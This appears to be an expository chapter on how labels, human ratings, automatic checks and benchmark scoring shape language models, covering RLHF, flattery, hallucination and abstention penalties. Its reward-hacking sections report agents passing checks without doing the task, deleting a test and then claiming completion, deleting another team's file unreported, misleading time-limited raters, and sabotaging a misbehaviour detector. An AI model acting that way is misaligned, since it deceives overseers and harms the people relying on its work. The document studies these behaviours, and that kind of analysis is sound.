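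Correcting a benchmark is harder when few people can answer its questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used domain experts and language models to check Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the total. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes language models, and they used models in the checks, so an independent replication would be useful.

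### One set of eye scans, two standards

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, and earlier studies of their agreement report kappas between 0.40 and 0.65. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade the same photographs independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This produced two reference standards for 1,813 images: the majority vote before discussion and the consensus after it.

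The consensus identified moderate or worse disease in 210 images. The majority vote had missed 25 of them and labeled 22 of those completely healthy. The individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the 210. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would find about 87%, close to the 88% it did find. A majority vote corrects for one specialist's oversight but still misses a lesion that only one of the three has noticed.

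Krause and colleagues then tested several versions of a program against both standards. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one.

| Program, detecting moderate or worse disease | AUC by majority vote | AUC by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
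| Full set of improvements | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The original program scored higher against the majority vote than against the consensus, and the improvements looked smaller. The gap between the two standards was larger for mild disease, whose signs may cover only a few pixels. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by less than 1% when measured against the majority vote. The majority vote had missed the same faint lesions that were lost in the blurred images, so a developer who had only those labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

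### Disagreement as noise or as information

Most annotation projects treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it with clearer instructions, more annotators or adjudication. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects that this assumes a single ground truth. People may also differ because the question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and she argues that this variation matters at every stage, from data to evaluation.

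Krause and colleagues' study contains examples of both mistakes about what is in the picture and unclear definitions. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and in 20% the dispute was over marks such as dust on the lens. The retina specialists also found that the official definitions left grey areas, for instance between moderate and severe disease. They resolved many of their disagreements by agreeing on finer definitions than doctors normally use, but three other specialists might have agreed on different ones.

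Dictionary meanings raise the same problem. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three lexicographers which listed sense of a word fitted a sentence. On the hard cases, their agreement was only 0.54, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the lexicographers agreed more and the models' accuracy also rose. Much of the disagreement thus came from distinctions too fine for even professionals to draw consistently. The researchers used a two-out-of-three rule to choose one label per item for their benchmark, but they also published each lexicographer's choice and reasons.

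Whether a model is trained on individual votes or majority votes affects what it learns. Suppose 60% of people find a certain kind of comment insulting. A model trained by log loss on individual votes will learn a probability of 60%. If the developer instead trains it on the majority vote of five random people, it will learn about 68%, the probability that at least three of the five find the comment insulting. With panels of 101 people, it will learn about 98%. All three models would be perfectly calibrated against their own labels. A moderator can use the last model to find out what most people think, but needs the first to estimate how many people a comment will offend.

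### Can a model be better than its labellers?

If human labels define what is correct, it may seem impossible to show that a model is better than its labellers. This argument has three premises: a model can learn only what its labellers knew, the labellers are always right when judged by their own labels, and the labels are the only way to tell who is right.

A model can be more accurate than its training labels when the labelling errors are random. If annotators label 70% of similar cat pictures "cat" and the rest as various other animals, a model trained on these labels will answer "cat" every time and always be right. But the model will learn systematic errors. If all the annotators mistake one species of snake for another, the model will too, much as the larger models did in Northcutt and colleagues' study.

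The second premise holds for one person working alone, but not for each member of a panel. Measured against the consensus of three retina specialists, Krause and colleagues' program had a weighted kappa of 0.84, which penalises larger differences in grade more heavily. The specialists' independent grades scored 0.80, 0.82 and 0.91, so the program agreed with the consensus more closely than two of the people who set it. It still could not have beaten the consensus itself, since any departure from it counted as an error.

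The third premise fails wherever there is an independent check. Suppose three radiologists call a shadow on a scan harmless, a program calls it cancer, and a biopsy finds a tumour. Enough such cases would show that the program is better, but only if doctors also follow up patients whom the radiologists cleared. If doctors biopsy only patients they already suspect have cancer, nobody will confirm the tumours that only the program detected. In mathematics, a checker can verify each step of a proof without relying on the answer key, though someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches the question.

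Experts can also overturn a label when they review it again, particularly if they have new evidence. Volkov and colleagues corrected a snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical species, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also report that annotators reviewed difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases. This shows that the model could correct the annotators, but not that it was better overall, since they kept their own answer in the other half. Philippov and colleagues have stronger evidence about training labels. They had language models relabel an established training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it, changing nothing else. The systems' scores rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled.

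The argument is strongest for matters of taste, where no biopsy or proof can settle the question. Chatbot developers often face this when they ask raters which of two answers they prefer. Even so, a model can predict other people's judgements better than a single labeller does. If 60% of people find a comment insulting, a labeller picked at random will agree with the majority 60% of the time, while a model that has learned the majority view will agree every time. Whether that makes the model a better judge of insults depends on whether the majority's opinion is the right standard.

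## Rewards from raters, tests and model graders

A rater, a test or another model gives a reward by scoring what the model has written, whereas a label fixes the right answer in advance. Rewards therefore let developers train on tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting a tactful email. But training then favours answers that score well, even if they are incorrect.

### Learning from pairs of answers

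Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, users type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

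The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If 70% of raters prefer output A to output B, A's score should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Developers fit the scores to the raters' actual choices by minimizing log loss.

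The formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, it predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. Real raters may not behave like this. If most of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. No particular score therefore means "correct" or "good enough". A rater who sees two wrong answers still picks one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

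In the second stage, developers adjust the language model's probabilities p(y) for each answer y to maximise the average of

r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where p₀(y) is the probability before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its strength. The best solution makes p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose someone asks for comments on a weak business plan. The original model gives a frank answer 60% of the time and a flattering one 40% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the flattering answer.

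| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

With a weak penalty, the model flatters nearly everyone, even though three in ten raters preferred frankness. A model trained by log loss on the raters' choices would have reproduced the 70–30 split. This is one way reinforcement learning can spoil the calibration a model acquired in pretraining. If the developer now calls the model reliable, they are claiming that these raters, in the time they had, would usually prefer its answers.

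### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much raters' approval can diverge from correctness. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could check the raters as well as the models. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests (34 on average). Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one.

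The researchers used two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. For the reading questions they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, the other on choices from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, raters had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between two raters.

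Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

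| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The last column gives the false positive rate on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

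Like the original models, the trained models invented evidence, but their inventions were more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that raters wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the rater wrote.

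Wen and colleagues checked whether the raters had put in less effort, and found that they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When they ran the same training with actual correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled raters far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the criterion, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

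The size of the effect is less certain. The models date from 2023, the programming result is based on ten students, and the study did not vary the raters' skill. An expert with an afternoon would judge answers by a different criterion than a freelancer with three minutes, and would probably accept fewer wrong ones.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users. The model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.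 OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Weights can have this effect. For example, suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward and accuracy the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If each makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60, even though the answers and the accuracy of both signals are unchanged.

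OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis after the event. Several things changed in the same update, so the account cannot establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

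### Automatic checks and model graders

Human ratings are slow and expensive, but a program can check the output of many tasks instead. In mathematics, it can compare the model's final answer with the answer key, and in programming, it can run unit tests. Persuasive style and fatigue don't affect these checks, but the checks examine only part of the work.

Suppose a model must write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests check that it returns "no" for 2023, "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 1900. A function that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year passes all three tests and earns the full reward, though it is wrong for 2028. Answer matching has similar gaps. It rewards a correct number even if the model reached it through invalid reasoning, and a crude version may reject "0.5" because the answer key lists "1/2".

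For essays, medical advice or customer service, developers can have another language model grade the output against written instructions. A model grader can recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are equal, but it makes mistakes that training can exploit. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. If the model learns to write wrong answers in a style that the grader accepts 80% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.905 with no gain in accuracy. A developer who relied on the grader's original error rates would conclude that the model was now right 94% of the time.

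Such behaviour is generally called reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. METR reports that the same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they evidently understood what users wanted.

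### Measured rates of reward hacking

Counting reward hacks requires a second criterion, stricter than the check being gamed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in a setting where the agents could easily write the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files. They compared three ways of detecting these hacks: extra tests that the agent never saw, a model that judged the code, and a record of changes to the test files. The model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

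A forum post, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, also used a model judge on a benchmark where agents try to make existing code run faster. Several runs of GPT-5 voted on each solution, and the team checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand while tuning the method. On average, the judge classified 30% of a model's solutions as hacks, many of which the benchmark's correctness tests had missed. Efroni warns that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable, and instead uses tasks with planted hacks that a program can detect automatically. The count is then dependable for the planted hacks, though an agent may also find others.

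The security company Gray Swan publishes rates for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it updated on 2 December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these four from November:

| Model | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
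| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |

The press report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gives an estimate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. With ranges that wide, a difference of 0.3 points is not a sound basis for choosing between the two OpenAI models, but the gap between them and Gemini 4 Hydrogen is much harder to attribute to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

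Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve tampering with a scorer. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

Reward hacking rates are hard to compare between studies because the definitions and tasks differ. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby files. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 0% result doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave Gray Swan's shared file alone.

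Reward hacking also occurs in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that the job was complete.

### Does training on checks cause it?

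Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, also cites his finding that in 72% of the episodes, the model wrote out a rationale for the exploit. He suggests that models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If so, asking a model whether it cheated may not reveal much.

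Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward hacking, even when hacks are available. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to learn to hack. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacks from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples. A model has to happen to use an exploit before a reward can reinforce it, so the same faulty check may badly damage one model without affecting another.

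An Anthropic experiment suggests that the damage from a faulty check can spread to other behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to hide its aims and cooperate with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human preferences improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

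Strict warnings against hacking during training led to more of the wider misbehaviour, while telling the model that hacking was allowed led to much less. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate a high reward with breaking rules. But the researchers had supplied the hints, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

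### Adding a score for confidence

A reward can distort stated confidence even when the check is perfect. Wen and colleagues asked their raters how confident they were in each verdict. A student judging programs earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, and $2 for answering 50%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%. A student who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and warned readers not to treat the stated confidences as true probabilities.

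The usual reward for language models has a related fault, which is that it ignores the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gives an answer with a stated confidence q, and earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability c of being right, the expected reward is c, whether the model states 5%, 60% or 100%. The reward therefore does not train the model to bring q closer to c, and the rest of training may move q in any direction.

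Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair this by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

y − (q − y)².

Its expected value is c − [c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q²], which simplifies to c² − (q − c)². The second term is zero when q equals c, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. The expected value is then c², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The highest expected value is 0.36 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and 0.09 for one that is 30% likely.

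Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training used only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0%. The choice of scoring rule matters too. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even with an accurate confidence of 50%. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0% would earn 0, so training would favour the absurd answer.

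Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. With the right/wrong reward, the model answered about 63% of questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy gets if it claims near-certainty every time. With the combined reward, accuracy was about 62% and the calibration error was 0.03. On other kinds of question, the combined reward still gave better calibration than the right/wrong reward, but its calibration error was larger than on HotpotQA. A user who wants to know which answers to double-check would give up one point of accuracy for better calibration, but a leaderboard that counts right answers would rank the overconfident model first.

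*TruthRL* (2025) leaves out numerical confidence and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected reward for answering is 2c − 1, so it should abstain when c is below 50%. Models trained this way hallucinated less than models trained on a right/wrong reward. But users learn less from each answer than they would if it came with a confidence level, because a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure both just answer.

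In all these schemes, y is the result of the check. Suppose developers used the combined reward with the model grader described above, which came to accept 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A model could then earn the best score for confidence by stating the probability that the grader would accept each answer. If 70% of its answers were right, its stated confidence would average 90.5%.

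## How tests score wrong answers and abstentions

Two imaginary systems, A and B, take the same test of 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 780 right and 220 wrong. System B answers 600, gets 570 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 400. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system gets right, so A scores 78% and B scores 57%. But of the questions each system answers, A gets 78% right and B gets 95% right.

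A quiz team would choose A, since a wrong answer carries no penalty. A pharmacist who acts on the answers without checking them would probably choose B and look up the other 400 questions elsewhere. To rank the systems with a single number, the test designer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Deriving the error penalty

Suppose the test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. A system whose answer has a probability c of being right expects c − (1 − c)L points if it gives that answer. This is more than zero when c/(1 − c) is greater than L. If the designer wants systems to answer only when they are more than t confident, answering must be worth exactly zero at c = t, which gives

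L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is therefore 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Ordinary accuracy has a penalty of zero, so any guess is worth making.

| Answer only if confidence is above | Error penalty | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | **780** | 570 |
| 50% | 1 | **560** | 540 |
| 75% | 3 | 120 | **480** |
| 90% | 9 | −1,200 | **300** |

The two systems tie when 780 − 220L = 570 − 30L, which gives L = 210/190, or about 1.1, and a threshold of 210/400, or 52.5%. This threshold is how often A's additional answers are right on balance, since A gives 400 more answers than B, with 210 more right and 190 more wrong. A suits someone who would act on answers of that quality, and B suits someone who needs better odds. With a penalty of 9, A scores below zero, which is worse than a program that abstains on every question.

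The designer can get the same ranking without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, A scores 780 and B scores 570 + 300 = 870. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiments because they find its incentives easier to understand.

Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as tests that deduct points for wrong answers. If a question has five options and a correct answer earns one point, a quarter-point penalty gives blind guessing an average score of zero.

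### The argument that tests encourage guessing

The proof about pretraining in the section on loss functions explains why a base model produces false statements. It doesn't explain why so many survive the later stages of training, which developers use partly to remove them. Kalai and colleagues' explanation has three premises:

1. Most influential tests give an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer.
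2. A guess has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero.
3. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models.

They conclude that development favours models that guess when they are uncertain.

The second premise is easy to prove. If there are finitely many possible answers and one is right, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a guess at an unknown birthday has an expected score of about 1/365 of a point. The proof applies to any system, including one that can search the web. If the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

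To check the first premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for an abstention. In one of these, SWE-bench, a model must repair real software, and admitting failure scores the same as a broken repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Saying "I don't know" may therefore score lower than giving a partly invented answer.

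The survey covers only the most prominent tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests on which "unknown" is the right answer. One such question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the established benchmarks, because they think adding one good hallucination test would not be enough. Abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers. They compare this with a model opening too many answers with "Certainly", which a single test could stop because dropping the word barely affects the model's other scores.

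### The same questions under different instructions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's results for two of its small models, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, resemble the example of A and B. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made nearly three times as many errors.

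In a later experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested both models again, listing the newer one as GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions first without comment, then with a note that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | **20.6%** | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
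| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | **21.8%** | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction to guess reversed the ranking. It also showed that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Once told to guess, it answered an additional 62% of the questions but got only an additional 6% right, so on balance fewer than one in ten of its new answers were correct. In the first pair of results, it looked less knowledgeable than o4-mini because it had abstained on these questions instead of guessing.

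Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question state how it will be scored, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for the number of people a lift can carry. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't adjust to it, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty chosen. If the question states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold the penalty implies.

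They tested the idea on four larger models with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's average score per question without this check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
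|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the first column, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it. This supports the argument about incentives. The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse this decision, even if the model is never told about the penalty.

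Stating the rule raised scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. With no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question said that a wrong guess would lose no points.

Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for the third column the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains in that column therefore don't show whether abstaining helps. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model could follow stated penalties perfectly on a test and still guess when unsure in ordinary conversation.

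### Do developers choose models by accuracy?

The evidence for the third premise is indirect. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI publish results on several of the ten benchmarks when they release models. Developers evidently want good public scores, but this doesn't establish that they reject more cautious models to get them. The experiment with the consistency check shows what a developer would do if it relied on accuracy, but not that any developer does this. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor.

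Human raters may also cause some of the guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. A model trained on such a reward would learn to guess confidently even without public leaderboards, and new scoring rules for benchmarks would not fix this. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

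A direct test would train many versions of one model, pick one by accuracy and another by a score that penalises errors, and compare how often each bluffs. The TruthRL experiment in the previous section comes close to this test, and it found that a reward with a penalty for errors produced fewer hallucinations than a right/wrong reward. This shows that scoring can change a model's behaviour when it is used directly in training. It is still uncertain how strongly public leaderboards influence what developers reward and release.

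The first premise has also become less true since 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now includes a measure of hallucination in its main Intelligence Index, though it gives this measure a weight of only 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

### Does a penalty make systems too cautious?

If a system can judge its own chances of being right, penalties for wrong answers don't favour making it abstain whenever a question looks difficult. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 90% likely to be right is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, which the system loses by abstaining.

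A model that always abstains can outscore an overconfident one. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero, higher than any of them. This ranking is correct for a user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, because she would be better off not asking the models.

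A penalty of 3 is too high for a user with less at stake. Someone trying to remember the title of a film may welcome a suggestion that is only 30% likely to be right, since they will recognise the title when they see it. Under this penalty, the suggestion has an expected score of 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 points, so a model trained with it would learn to withhold the suggestion. An open rubric solves this problem on a test by stating the penalty in each question, but in everyday use the model has to infer the stakes from what the user asks.

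Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves out useful replies in between. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, and more helpful than "I don't know", but a test that requires a day and a month gives it no credit.

Measuring caution also requires choosing questions that a system should decline to answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked language models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and research papers and others about works the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. A benchmark that tested abstention only with invented works would make models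 look more cautious than they are about real but little-known ones.

### What counts as an error

So far each answer has been right or wrong as a whole, but a long answer contains many claims, and the scorer has to decide what makes a claim wrong. The main part of HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every topic except programming, a judge model splits the answers into separate claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can.

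Fan and colleagues count a cited claim as a hallucination if it has either of two failures. In a reference failure, the cited source doesn't exist or the answer gets its details wrong. In a content failure, the source doesn't support the claim. In one content failure, an answer stated that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper is real, but it says that the answers to the test's questions should not change over time.

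| Model, on research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | **6.4%** | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | **29.5%** |

The two models with web search cited nonexistent sources at similar rates, 6.4% and 7.0%, so a test that checked only whether sources exist would rate them about equally. But when the sources were read, unsupported claims were far more common in GPT-5.2-thinking's answers than in the other model's, at 51.6% against 29.5%. Web search removed most of the invented references but did much less to make the claims match their sources.

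Some of the gap between the models may reflect their choice of sources. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so GPT-5.2-thinking may have cited papers whose full text it could not read. A scientist might still prefer a paper to an encyclopedia if the paper supports the claim.

The judge makes mistakes too. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. The judge's errors could therefore explain a difference of a few points in content failures, but probably not a difference of 22 points, unless the judge treats the two models' sources very differently.

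Error rates also depend on whether a test counts claims or whole responses. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of responses with five claims will contain at least one error. For programming, Fan and colleagues count the share of whole responses that contain an error, because a search for a single function call may miss a definition elsewhere in the code. HalluHard's headline figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, 30.2%, is the average of three per-claim rates and one per-response rate.

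Researchers also disagree about which mistakes are hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning, such as adding 1 and 1 to get 3. *HalluWorld* (2026) counts any output that contradicts a specified reference world, such as the position on a chessboard, including errors in reasoning about the situation. It also separates misread facts, misremembered decisions and reliance on false information, because each needs a different remedy. A developer could lower the hallucination rate on one of these benchmarks without changing it on the other.

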